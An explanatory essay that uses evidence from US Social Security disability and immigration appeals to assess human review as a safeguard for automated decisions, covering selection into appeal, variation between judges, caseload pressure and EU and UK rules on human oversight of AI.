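# What evidence from mass administrative appeals says about human review as an AI safeguard

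## How mass appeals work and what human review is expected to catch

Mass adjudication means deciding individual claims in very large numbers under common rules. Benefit agencies, immigration courts and health insurers all do it. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues report in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, and that state adjudicators handle millions more. A person who loses can usually ask someone to review the decision. Many of the American procedures for this go back to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court ruling on welfare payments, after which agencies adopted hearings and other court-like steps. According to Ames and colleagues, the premise was that officials would get more cases right if people had the procedural rights they would have in court.

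Legislators and companies now make a similar promise about artificial intelligence (AI), that a human will check important decisions a program makes or recommends about people. The public seems to want this. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Appeal systems have tried much the same idea for decades, and their records show how many people appealed, how often reviewers changed the result and how much depended on who reviewed the file. Those records are evidence about whether human reviewers can catch an error that a program repeats across thousands of cases, or whether their presence mainly makes the program's decisions look legitimate.

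### The path of one denied claim

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA sends the medical question to a state office, where an examiner reads the file and refuses the claim. That refusal is the first decision, which means the decision that an official, a computer program or both together make on a claim before any review.

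She can first ask for reconsideration, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) defines in *Administrative Review Process* as a re-examination of the record with an opportunity to add evidence. She may never speak to the person who does it. For Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the benefit for people with little money, reviewers can reconsider medical issues only by going through the file, according to the SSA's *Overview of the Administrative Review (Appeals) Process* (2023). The agency has not always been sure it needs this step. From 1999, ten states sent appeals straight to a hearing, and the SSA finished restoring reconsideration there only in 2020, according to its *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026).

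If the agency still refuses, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who decides cases. Under the US regulations in the online eCFR, she can submit new evidence, examine the evidence behind the refusal, and bring and question witnesses. The judge can also question her and consider issues that nobody raised at the earlier stages.

After the hearing, the claimant can ask the Appeals Council, the SSA's last internal level, to review the decision. The Council can turn down her request, decide the case itself, or order a remand, which sends the case back to a judge for another decision. Under the Social Security Administration's *Cases the Appeals Council will review*, late evidence must be new and material, concern the period up to the hearing decision, and have a reasonable probability of changing the outcome, and she needs a good reason for not having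 produced it sooner. After the Council, she can sue in a federal district court. Every step has a deadline, and a claimant who misses one without good cause may lose the right to go further. The whole process can take several years.

The hearing is a fresh review: the judge decides the case anew, often with evidence that the state examiner never saw. The judge goes by the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. The court's review is deferential and asks only whether the decision was reasonable or adequately supported. The court looks for substantial evidence, which the eCFR defines as whatever "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". Suppose three doctors report that the warehouse worker cannot sit for more than an hour, and a fourth reports that she can. Most judges would probably find for her. But if her judge believed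 the fourth doctor, a court could think the judge mistaken and still uphold the refusal, because one reasoned medical report may be adequate support.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how low that bar is. A vocational expert had testified against a claimant but refused to hand over the private survey data behind the testimony. The Court held that the testimony could still count as substantial evidence. A year later, in a ruling available on FindLaw, a federal appeals court called its own review of such cases "highly deferential" and repeated the Supreme Court's statement that the threshold "is not high". A claimant can therefore have her case reviewed at every level while only one or two people consider whether she is actually disabled.

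### What the measures show

The appeal rate is the share of adverse first decisions that people appeal. The reversal rate, also called the overturn rate, is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. Both are easy to misread. If an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 400 people appeal, and reviewers reverse 200 of those refusals, the appeal rate is 40% and the reversal rate is 50%, but the reviewers have changed only 20% of all the refusals. Even if they decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 200 to 800, because nobody reviewed the 600 that were not appealed.

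Statisticians would call this a selection problem. Selection into appeal means that some wrong decisions reach a reviewer and others never do. About six in ten people who are refused Social Security Disability Insurance, the benefit for those with a work record, do not ask for reconsideration, according to Allsup (2026). Allsup sells representation to claimants and so has a reason to publicise this figure, but it comes from the Social Security Administration's own workload data for 2025. The reversal rate alone doesn't show why people drop out. If they mostly had weak claims, the rate exaggerates the agency's mistakes, but if they were mostly ill or confused by the letter, it may hide the worst ones.

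A reversal also does not prove that the first stage made an error. The hearing judge may have seen a new scan, or the claimant's back may have got worse in the meantime. A system that counts remands as reversals will also appear to correct more errors than one that does not. The SSA cautions in its 2026 report that its approval rates for recent years will fall as more cases finish, because approvals generally go through faster than denials. The agency believes that only a database that follows claims through all the stages gives a complete picture. Building its own takes about 200 steps and two to four months each year.

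Another measure, adjudicator variance, is the difference in outcomes between decision-makers who handle comparable cases. If cases are assigned to judges at random, and one judge grants 70% of claims while another grants 30%, then for at least 40 of every 100 claimants the outcome depends on which judge they get. High variance is good evidence that some decisions are wrong, but officials who all follow the same mistaken instruction will agree with each other, so low variance is much weaker evidence that all the decisions are right.

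### Random error, systematic error and four conditions

A random error differs from case to case and has no common source. For example, a tired examiner might read "cannot lift more than five kilograms" as "can lift" and refuse a claim. The mistake affects only that file, and anyone who compares the doctor's letter with the decision will see it. A systematic error is the same mistake repeated across many cases because it comes from a shared rule, model or instruction. For example, a program might treat a single payment of back wages as regular monthly income, so that everyone who received back wages in the past year appears too well off to qualify. Each file looks in order because the payment is real and the arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer who has learned the same income rule may well reach the same answer.

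Appeals are better suited to one-off errors like the misread letter than to systematic ones like those in the back-wages program. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, who studied the checking systems of several US agencies, write in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* that when an agency makes systematic errors, individual appeals leave many of them undetected. For human review to stop a systematic error, four things have to happen.

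A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if the case reaches them. On appeal, this depends on the claimant, who has to know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong and act before the deadline. Errors in the claimant's favour hardly ever reach a reviewer through appeals, because few people contest a decision that benefits them.

The reviewer must recognise the error. That takes information from outside the decision, such as the claimant's account or knowledge of how the program works. It also takes time, and a reviewer who has none may rubber-stamp decisions, approving them without really examining the case. If a machine made the first decision, another risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection.

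The reviewer must be free and able to change the result. A reviewer who notices the problem may still not correct it if the standard of review requires deference to the original decision, if a superior has instructed otherwise, or if the reviewer is unsure whether the rule itself can be questioned.

Finally, the finding must change later decisions through feedback, which means using what reviews find to change the rule, model or practice that produced the error. The Appeals Council has one formal route to feedback, because its grounds for taking a case include a broad policy or procedural issue that may affect the public interest.

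A hypothetical example shows how much depends on feedback. Suppose the back-wages program wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year. If 40% of them appeal, reviewers spot the fault in half of the appeals, and they feel able to act on it 90% of the time, 1,800 people get their money and 8,200 do not. The next year, the program wrongly refuses another 10,000. Better reviewers would raise the 1,800 somewhat. But if one finding leads the agency to repair the program, wrongful refusals drop to zero the next year, and the agency can search its records for the people it has already refused. A single reviewer whose finding reaches whoever maintains the rule may therefore do more about a systematic error than reviewers who correct thousands of individual cases.

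### Three points at which a person can look

An official can review a program's recommendation and decide whether to sign it before the decision takes effect. In principle, this covers every case and prevents harm instead of repairing it. But the official has to keep up with the program's output, typically sees the same file the program used, and hears nothing from the person concerned.

Review on appeal comes later, covers far fewer cases, and is weakened by the selection already described. Its advantage is that an objection gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the decision and often some new evidence.

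An agency can also check a sample of its own decisions without waiting for a complaint, a practice known as quality review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged statistical checks in 1973 and again in December 2021, after a report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. Its 2021 recommendation lists several ways to choose cases: at random, at random within categories, by features that suggest trouble, or by taking every case. A random sample includes approvals as well as refusals, and it reaches people who would never have appealed. If a faulty rule spoils 2% of decisions, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, enough for an attentive reviewer to notice the repeated error. But quality review does not guarantee improvement. Ames and colleagues found that draft decisions reviewed this way at the US veterans' appeals board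 fared no better afterwards than those that were not.

### What the law now requires

European law has required some human review of automated decisions for years. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency is more likely to rely on a statute, which must lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 sets no minimum list of these. The European Commission proposed changes to the Article in a simplification package, the Digital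 Omnibus. A draft from the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, requires suppliers to build and deliver high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, an unusual requirement for a statute. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that a duty aimed at suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias does not give a caseworker with four minutes per file more time to review each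 one.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in migration and in access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI that forms part of products covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

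In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A token human signature therefore does not exempt a significant decision from the rules on automation. The organisation must still tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it, so the burden of challenging the decision falls back on that person.

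The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what "meaningful" requires. The reviewer should consider the decision early enough to affect the outcome, have the ability and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This should happen in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Reviewing every case is a sensible way to protect each individual, but under this standard sampling does not count, even though it is better for finding errors among people who never complain. Article 22 and the British safeguards also do not oblige an organisation that loses one challenge to revisit other decisions made in the same way. The AI Act comes closer, because it provides for overseers to detect and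 address anomalies and has a separate chapter on monitoring systems already on the market.

Organisations are not always good judges of whether their own staff meet the British test. The ICO's 2026 impact assessment cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator looked at that use automated recruitment tools likewise believed their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence indicated otherwise. Managers focused on the candidates the software had scored highly, and often rubber-stamped the low scores or did not look at them. Applicants whom the software had wrongly marked down were therefore among the least likely to have their applications read by a person.

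## Social Security disability hearings: variation between judges and the pressure of caseload

A Social Security hearing comes close to what the British regulator means by meaningful human involvement. The judge can change the result, can consider evidence that the first examiner lacked, and usually hears from the claimant directly. Yet a claimant's chance of winning depends heavily on which judge gets the case, even though all the judges apply the same statute and regulations.

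### What a judge decides, and what a win proves

The judge works through five questions in order and stops as soon as one settles the claim. The first is whether the claimant earns more than a set amount, which in 2017 was $1,170 a month for someone who is not blind. The second is whether the condition is severe and will last at least a year or end in death. The third is whether it matches, or is as serious as, an entry on the agency's list of impairments. If so, the claimant wins. The fourth is whether she can still do her old job. If she can't, the fifth is whether she could do any other job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy.

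The last two questions leave the most room for judgment, because they depend on an estimate of the most a person can still do despite her symptoms. One judge might conclude that the warehouse worker with the back injury could manage a desk job if she stood up every half hour, and another that pain would keep her at home too often for any employer to tolerate. The SSA made 29% of its disability decisions on these two questions in 2000 and 49% in 2014, according to *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

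About 30% of the people who eventually get disability benefits get them at a hearing or later. The earlier refusals were not necessarily all mistakes, because the evidence and the claimant's health may have changed by then. Claimants also get older while they wait, and the average hearing decision in fiscal year 2016 took 543 days. The agency's rules are more lenient for older age groups, on the assumption that older people find it harder to change occupation, so a claimant who turns 55 while waiting may qualify under rules that excluded her before. GAO calculated that a 55-year-old's odds of winning were 4.3 times those of a similar 35-year-old.

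Most claimants also have help by this stage. In the nine years that GAO studied, 77% had a lawyer at the hearing and another 12% had some other representative. The odds of winning were 2.9 times as high for claimants with a representative as for those without one. Part of that gap may exist because representatives, who get paid only if the claimant wins, turn away weak cases, and part because they collect medical records and present the case. GAO could not separate the two effects. If the added records made the difference, the judge reached a better result because the file was fuller, and the reversal is not evidence that the examiner reasoned badly from the thinner one.

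### The spread between judges

In fiscal year 2023, 1,062 judges each disposed of more than 200 cases. On average they allowed 57% of the claims they decided, but their individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). One judge who allowed 91% worked in the same hearing office as a judge who allowed 21%.

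These are raw rates, not adjusted for the claimants' age or illness. Comparisons within an office are more informative than the national range, because SSA policy is to assign cases to judges in rotation, oldest first, so judges who share an office should get a similar mix of claims. The judge at 6% issued most of their decisions in Las Vegas, where the office average was 57%. Chance cannot explain gaps this large either. Each of the 24 judges with the most extreme rates decided at least 160 cases. For a judge with a long-run rate of 57% who decides 160 cases a year, chance alone would keep the annual rate between about 49% and 65% in 19 years out of 20.

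Staff of the SSA's inspector general, its internal auditor, interviewed 27 employees at nine hearing offices about the causes of this variation. Twelve said that judges can interpret the same evidence differently. Others mentioned access to healthcare, which affects how much medical evidence a claimant can produce, or local industries that cause particular injuries. Healthcare and industry might explain why one office allows more claims than another, but they poorly explain a 70-point gap between two judges in the same office.

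The SSA Office of the Inspector General also reports that the rates of 17 of the 24 judges "generally aligned" with their offices' averages. Seventeen is also the number of judges who were on the same side of the national average as their offices, which is a very loose test of alignment. A Cleveland judge who allowed 14% of claims in an office that averaged 55% would pass it.

GAO accounted for differences between cases statistically. It analyzed about 3.3 million decisions on adult disability claims from fiscal years 2007 to 2015, excluding dismissals, approvals without a hearing, and decisions judges made in their first year. It held constant the claimant's age, impairment, education and work history, whether a representative or expert took part, the hearing office, local unemployment and several other factors, then estimated how different judges would decide a typical claim. A strict judge,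 at the 5th percentile, would allow it 42% of the time, compared with 88% for a judge at the 95th percentile.

The gap was 55 points before any adjustment and 46 points after, so the factors GAO could measure accounted for only about a sixth of the original difference. The estimated gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles was still 20 points, so a few extreme judges were not responsible for all of the variation. The gap between the strictest and most generous hearing offices, measured in the same way as the 46 points, was 19 points. The gap between judges narrowed only slightly over the period.

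GAO's data did not measure how severe a claimant's impairment was or how much work the person could still do, a central question in many hearings. Random assignment largely makes up for this serious gap, since severe cases should be spread evenly between strict and generous judges, and GAO used only cases that the SSA should have assigned at random. The analysts did not try to determine which judges were right. The strict ones might be turning away disabled people, the generous ones might be approving people who could work, or both.

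### What the Appeals Council can see

The Appeals Council is partly responsible for deciding which judges are wrong. The inspector general's auditors checked its record on 24 judges, the 12 most generous and the 12 strictest, and found that it had agreed with most of them more than 70% of the time. The auditors took this to mean that the judges' decisions were generally accurate, and that a very high or low allowance rate does not by itself indicate error.

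All these judges could have been reasonable only if the law permits a very wide range of answers. SSA officials told GAO that the appeals that judges hear are often not clear-cut, and two careful people can disagree about how long someone with a damaged spine can sit. A judge who usually settles near one end of the range the law permits has done nothing wrong. But in the office with judges at 91% and 21%, the law would have to permit either answer for about 70 of every 100 claimants. Rules that loose would give a disabled person very little assurance of getting benefits.

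The other possibility is that the Council cannot see the difference. It is counted as agreeing with a judge if substantial evidence supports the decision and no legal error or abuse of discretion justifies a remand or reversal. This is close to the undemanding standard courts use, and two judges could both meet it while deciding the same file in opposite ways. Each decision might look adequate on its own, and a difference between the judges would appear only in a count of a few hundred decisions.

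The Council also sees mostly refusals. Only about 2.6% of requests for review in fiscal year 2016 concerned decisions that were fully or partly in the claimant's favour. The judge with the highest approval rate in 2023, in Greensboro, North Carolina, allowed 95% of 244 claims and refused about 13. Even if the Council reviewed all 13 refusals and agreed with them, it would learn almost nothing about the 231 approvals, where a judge this generous is most likely to have made mistakes. Appeals are a better check on the strictest judges, because most of their mistakes would be refusals, which claimants can appeal.

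Some of the agreement rates are also based on very few decisions. The Council reviewed between 2 and 159 decisions per judge, and a judge with two reviewed decisions can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Seventy percent is not a high threshold either, since it allows disagreement in up to three cases out of ten, whereas in fiscal year 2016 the Council sent back 13% of all the decisions it reviewed.

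Some evidence helps to choose between these explanations. SSA staff reviewed 12 of the 24 judges in depth, sampling between 35 and 61 decisions from each, including both approvals and refusals. They found that some conclusions lacked substantial evidence, some records were incomplete, and judges had not fully evaluated some of the evidence. The inspector general's staff did not check whether these reviewers were right, and the agency may have picked judges it already suspected. Still, the reviewers found legal faults, which are harder to attribute to reasonable disagreement than a high or low allowance rate is.

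Federal court decisions give another reason to doubt that the judges' decisions are generally accurate. In a 2013 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) noted that courts had been sending 45% of Social Security cases back to the agency. People who sue are a small group and probably have stronger cases than most. But the SSA had treated these decisions as final, and the courts also apply a deferential standard, so the Appeals Council seems to miss many errors even by its own lenient test. ACUS concluded that the differences between judges suggested inconsistent, "if not inaccurate", decisions. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports a claim of general accuracy. An agreement rate above 70% shows that a judge's decisions are usually defensible when challenged, but doesn't establish whether they are correct.

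### Five hundred decisions a year

In October 2007 the SSA's chief judge asked every judge to issue 500 to 700 legally sufficient decisions a year, to reduce a large backlog. The agency counts dismissals towards the total. Five hundred a year is about two per working day, which leaves a judge under four hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing, reach a decision, instruct the staff member who writes it up, and edit the draft. The agency later told judges to schedule an average of at least 50 hearings a month, and those who fell short could lose permission to work from home.

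GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), a separate report on the targets, found that the SSA had kept no record of how it chose 500. Officials said that most judges were already issuing that many decisions, but in the agency's data only 34% had done so in 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007. These figures include judges who worked only part of the year. By 2021 the average case file was five times its earlier length, and the SSA had never formally reviewed the target. The share of full-time judges who met it reached 81% in 2019 and fell to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices.

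GAO surveyed the judges at six offices, and 47 of the 54 who replied said the target was too high. They were not a representative sample, and judges have an interest in a lower target. GAO's comparison with other agencies is more telling. It looked at the three agencies with the most judges of this kind after the SSA, which handle Medicare, veterans' and labour cases, and found that none set individual output targets.

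The judges' union argued that the target pushed its members towards approving claims. A claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, so an approval needs little explanation, while a refusal has to withstand review by the Appeals Council and possibly a court. Randall Frye, then the union's president, said in the Washington Examiner's *Judges' lawsuit* that an approval might run to three pages and a refusal to 15 or 20. If the agency set its targets too high, he said, "the easy way out is to pay the case". He also told the Associated Press that he had never approved a claim just to clear it and could not name a judge who had. A Courthouse News columnist found that statement hard to reconcile with the union's lawsuit.

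The statistics are mixed on whether judges who decide more cases approve a higher share of them. A federal appeals court noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases do, but GAO found in its 2017 report no meaningful association between a judge's output and allowance rate after holding other factors constant. The 2023 figures are also inconclusive. Eleven of the 12 strictest judges decided fewer cases than the average for their office colleagues, as one would expect if refusals take longer, but so did nine of the 12 most generous judges.

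None of these comparisons tests the effect of introducing the target, because it applied to every judge at once. The target may have made all judges somewhat more inclined to approve claims, and comparing fast judges with slow ones would not reveal that. But it cannot be the main cause of the differences between judges. By fiscal year 2023, the SSA had no minimum in force and judges averaged about 300 dispositions, yet their allowance rates still ranged from 6% to 95%.

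### Huntington and the high-volume judges

Approvals can escape scrutiny for years. David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, allowed nearly 99% of claims between 2005 and his retirement in 2011, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014). When SSA staff examined a random sample of 128 of his decisions in 2011, they found only one hearing that had lasted longer than five minutes. His colleagues had complained for decades, alleging sham hearings and collusion with claimants' representatives. In 2017 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for his part in a scheme with a lawyer to fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of people.

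The SSA's way of checking its judges made Judge Daugherty's crimes hard to detect. Before 2010 the agency generally reviewed only the decisions that claimants appealed, and the claimants he approved had no reason to appeal. His quick approvals also reduced the backlog. The committee found that the SSA had done nothing to assess the quality of decisions by judges who decided very large numbers of cases. It estimated the lifetime value of the benefits Daugherty awarded at about $2.5 billion, including benefits for people who really were disabled.

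The House committee's chairmen also asked for an audit that did not depend on a few notorious judges. The inspector general's staff looked for every judge who had disposed of at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85% in each of two or more fiscal years between 2007 and 2013. They found 44, about 4% of the SSA's judges, who had together allowed about 180,000 claims. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) reports on a random sample of 275 of those allowances.

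The auditors thought the judge had explained the decision properly in 31 cases. In 28 the file was missing or incomplete. In the other 216 they saw problems with the quality of the decision, and they referred these to the SSA's own quality reviewers. Those reviewers would have let 88 stand, sent 108 back to the judge, reversed five outright, and made smaller changes to the remaining 15. The two sets of reviewers therefore disagreed about 41% of the flagged cases, sometimes because the agency's reviewers found support in the medical records that the judge had not spelled out.

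From this the auditors estimated that 38 of the 275 claimants, or 14%, should not have been allowed benefits. Only five of the 38 are outright reversals, in which someone had read the file and concluded that the claim should have failed. Another 29 come from assuming that judges would have refused or dismissed about 27% of the 108 remanded claims, the rate for earlier remands from the same group. The last four are an allowance for the missing files. Scaled up to all the claims the 44 judges allowed, the estimate comes to about 24,900 wrong approvals and $2 billion in payments.

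An earlier check, in fiscal year 2011, gives a firmer comparison. SSA staff reviewed a random national sample of approvals before the agency paid any benefits. They sent back 17% of all judges' approvals and 32% of those by the 44 fast and generous judges. After the remands, about 4% of all the sampled approvals ended in a refusal or dismissal, compared with 9% for the 44. Their approvals were therefore roughly twice as likely as the average to be overturned, though most survived. Because the auditors selected judges who were both fast and generous, the comparison cannot show whether speed caused the difference. It also covers only approvals, so it cannot show how many disabled people other judges wrongly refused.

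The SSA responded to the concern about volume by limiting new assignments to 1,200 cases per judge in fiscal year 2012, and by 2014 it had cut the limit to 840. Even under the lower limit, a judge could receive more than three new cases per working day.

### The judges' case for independence

The law forbids the SSA to reduce this variation by telling the judges at the extremes to move towards the middle. Since 1946, federal statute has protected administrative law judges from pressure by the agencies whose decisions they check. Judges must follow the SSA's rules and policies, but the agency may not press them to decide a case in a particular way or to allow a particular percentage of claims. It cannot give them performance ratings. It can suspend or remove a judge only after a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, finds good cause, and the SSA understands the Board's rulings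 to exclude discipline based solely on how a judge decides cases.

This protection matters to claimants because the SSA is under pressure to limit spending, and a judge who feared for their job might refuse more people. But independence covers the judge's view of the evidence, not agency policy. A judge who concludes that state examiners keep underestimating back pain can keep finding for claimants, but must still apply a binding policy they think is wrong. Review by independent judges is therefore weakest against systematic errors written into the agency's own rules, while judges' freedom in weighing evidence produces much of the variation between them.

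The union argued in court that the production target violated this independence because it changed the mix of approvals and refusals. Judge Posner rejected the claim for the appeals court in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015). He compared the judges to a worker who debones chickens on a conveyor belt. If the employer speeds up the belt, he reasoned, the work gets worse, but nobody would say the employer had interfered with the worker's independence. He wrote that the argument would have had merit if the SSA had set the target to raise the number of awards, but the union had not alleged that. He added that a drastic limit, such as a 15-minute cap on hearings, might raise a serious constitutional question. Judge Ripple agreed with the result but warned that an agency could burden its judges so heavily that it defeated the protection Congress had intended. The court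 was deciding whether the judges had a legal remedy, and it did not find that their work was unaffected by the target.

In practice, the SSA has pressed judges on speed far more than on quality. Between 2007 and 2016, it issued about 1,330 written directives to individual judges. According to GAO, about 95% concerned timeliness and 2% compliance with policy. When GAO reported in 2017, every measure of hearing performance in the agency's published plan also concerned timeliness.

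The rules also restrict how the SSA can respond to a suspicious allowance rate. Staff may review approvals before payment, when they can still change the result, but they may not choose cases for this review based on who the judge was. They may examine a particular judge's work only after the decisions are final. By the time of the 2014 audit, regulations barred the agency from acting on any of the cases the auditors had referred. One claimant whose approval the reviewers would have reversed had received $39,816 and was still getting benefits.

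Even when a correction comes in time, the judge may not hear about it and so may not learn from it. The SSA generally returns a remanded case to the judge who decided it, but in an inspector general's sample, about half went to someone else.

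## Immigration and refugee appeals: which errors reach a reviewer

Appeals provide at least some check on the strictest Social Security judges. In the US immigration courts, that check can fail because many of the people whom the harshest judges order deported never appeal. The judges who most need correction may therefore be corrected no more often than their colleagues.

Someone who fears persecution in their home country can apply to an asylum officer for asylum, or request it as a defence after the government starts deportation proceedings. Immigration judges hear the deportation cases, which include many claims that asylum officers have turned down. These judges work for the Justice Department and lack the legal protection from their employer that Social Security judges have. An immigrant who loses can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the department,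 and then to a federal appeals court.

Immigrants may bring a lawyer, but the government does not pay for one, and winning brings no back payment from which a lawyer could take a share. Only 33% of people in deportation proceedings had representation in 2024, according to a figure cited by the federal district court in Washington, D.C., in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). By comparison, 89% of claimants in the Social Security hearings that GAO studied had a lawyer or other representative.

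### Same building, different odds

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions from all four levels of the asylum system: 133,000 by asylum officers, 140,000 by immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board and 4,215 by the federal appeals courts. It compared officials in the same office who decided claims from the same country. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%, and 60% of the officers had rates less than half the office average or more than one and a half times that average.

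Nationality is only a rough control, because one Colombian may be a journalist with written death threats and another may have a general fear of crime. But a clerk assigned the cases at random, which largely makes up for this, as in the Social Security comparisons. TRAC, a research group that publishes government records, notes that it relies on the immigration courts' own account that assignment was random.

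The gaps between judges were still very large when GAO controlled for differences between cases in 2008. In 14 of 19 courts, applicants who had first gone to an asylum officer were at least four times as likely to win with the most generous judge as with the strictest. Large gaps remained in November 2024, when TRAC reported that the highest and lowest asylum denial rates among judges on the New York court were 89 percentage points apart. The difference was at least 80 points in Arlington, Sacramento, Newark and Boston.

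Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that an applicant's chances varied with the quality of her lawyer, the judge's gender and the judge's earlier career. Lawyers may make a difference partly by producing fuller files, as at Social Security, but it is hard to see a similar explanation for the effect of the judge's gender. The researchers recommended better training and more effective and independent review on appeal, not quotas. Better review would help only if the wrong decisions reached the Board.

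### How a quick order escapes review

For *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016), David Hausman obtained the immigration courts' internal database through a freedom of information request and followed more than two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014, according to Stanford University's *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). He studied only people who were never in custody during their proceedings.

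His test depends on random assignment, which gives the judges in a court comparable cases. *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015), by the immigration law firm Fragomen, reports that in some courts the chance of a deportation order varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on the judge. The harsher judges must therefore have ordered the deportation of many people whom a colleague would have let stay. Some of those orders should look doubtful to a reviewer who applies one standard to everybody. If appeals worked as a check, the Board and the federal courts would reverse the harsher judges more often.

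Hausman found that some immigration judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board of Immigration Appeals and the courts were no more likely to reverse them.

The explanation starts with Hausman's finding that harsh judges are also less patient. In some courts, a case before an impatient judge ends months or even years sooner. Immigrants need that time because lawyers cost thousands of dollars, and it takes a while to save the money or find someone who charges less. An impatient judge may therefore close a case before the immigrant can hire a lawyer.

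People facing deportation without a lawyer might not apply for permission to stay. Hausman's example is cancellation of removal, which is open to people whose deportation would cause exceptional hardship to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident. When he wrote, applicants had to complete an eight-page form in English or provide a certified translation, and pay $100 or ask the judge to waive the fee. They then had to deliver copies of everything to the government's lawyers, along with a second form, a photograph, a fee receipt and details of their fingerprint appointment. They also had to prove to the judge that they had done so. The courts provided interpreters for hearings but did not translate the forms. From interviews and observation of hearings, Hausman concluded that many people who qualify never apply, especially if they have a harsh judge.

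If an immigrant does not apply to stay, the judge may have little to decide except whether she is deportable. Immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal. The Board of Immigration Appeals therefore sees an unusual selection of cases, overwhelmingly from people who had a lawyer and had applied to stay.

The same reversal rate can hide a large difference between two judges. Suppose a patient judge and a hurried judge each hear 100 comparable cases. The patient judge orders 30 people deported, and the hurried judge orders 90. For each judge, only 20 of those people have lawyers and appeal, and the Board reverses two of the 20 orders. Both judges have a reversal rate of 10%, but nobody has reviewed ten of the patient judge's orders or 70 of the hurried judge's.

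In the Social Security system, claimants drop out mostly for their own reasons, such as illness or a weak case. In Hausman's account, immigration judges also influence which of their own decisions get reviewed, though probably most don't intend to. The haste that produces a wrong order also tends to prevent the appeal, which makes the reversal rate nearly useless for comparing judges.

The Board could in principle correct the haste itself by overruling judges who refused to postpone a case, but its standard made this difficult. An immigrant had to show that the refusal caused her actual harm and materially affected the outcome. Hausman points out that the immigrants best able to show what evidence they would have produced are those who eventually found a lawyer and produced it, and the refusal had hurt them least. He proposes that reviewers ask only whether the immigrant acted reasonably,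 whether she inconvenienced the court, and how many postponements she had already had.

Selection may not fully explain the equal reversal rates. The Board generally defers to a judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so it might uphold both a harsh judge and a generous one on similar facts, much as the Social Security Appeals Council can. Hausman's data also stop in 2014 and exclude people in detention, who presumably find it even harder to hire a lawyer. But records show that people without lawyers rarely appeal, and the Board's deference doesn't affect cases it never reviews.

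Hausman proposed that the Board also review cases chosen at random, as the Appeals Council already does. A random sample would include the people who gave up, but reviewers might not find much in their files. If an immigrant never applied for asylum, the record may contain nothing about persecution for a reviewer to assess.

His more specific proposal avoids this problem. The Board would sample judges' decisions to grant or refuse postponements. A judge usually makes such a decision after a brief exchange with the immigrant, so a reviewer could read the transcript quickly and correct the decision while the case was still open. The reviewer would only need to judge whether the immigrant had been given a fair chance to present her asylum claim, not whether the claim was good. He also suggested translating and simplifying the forms and, most ambitiously, paying for lawyers, who would help immigrants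 directly and bring more of the harsh judges' orders before the Board.

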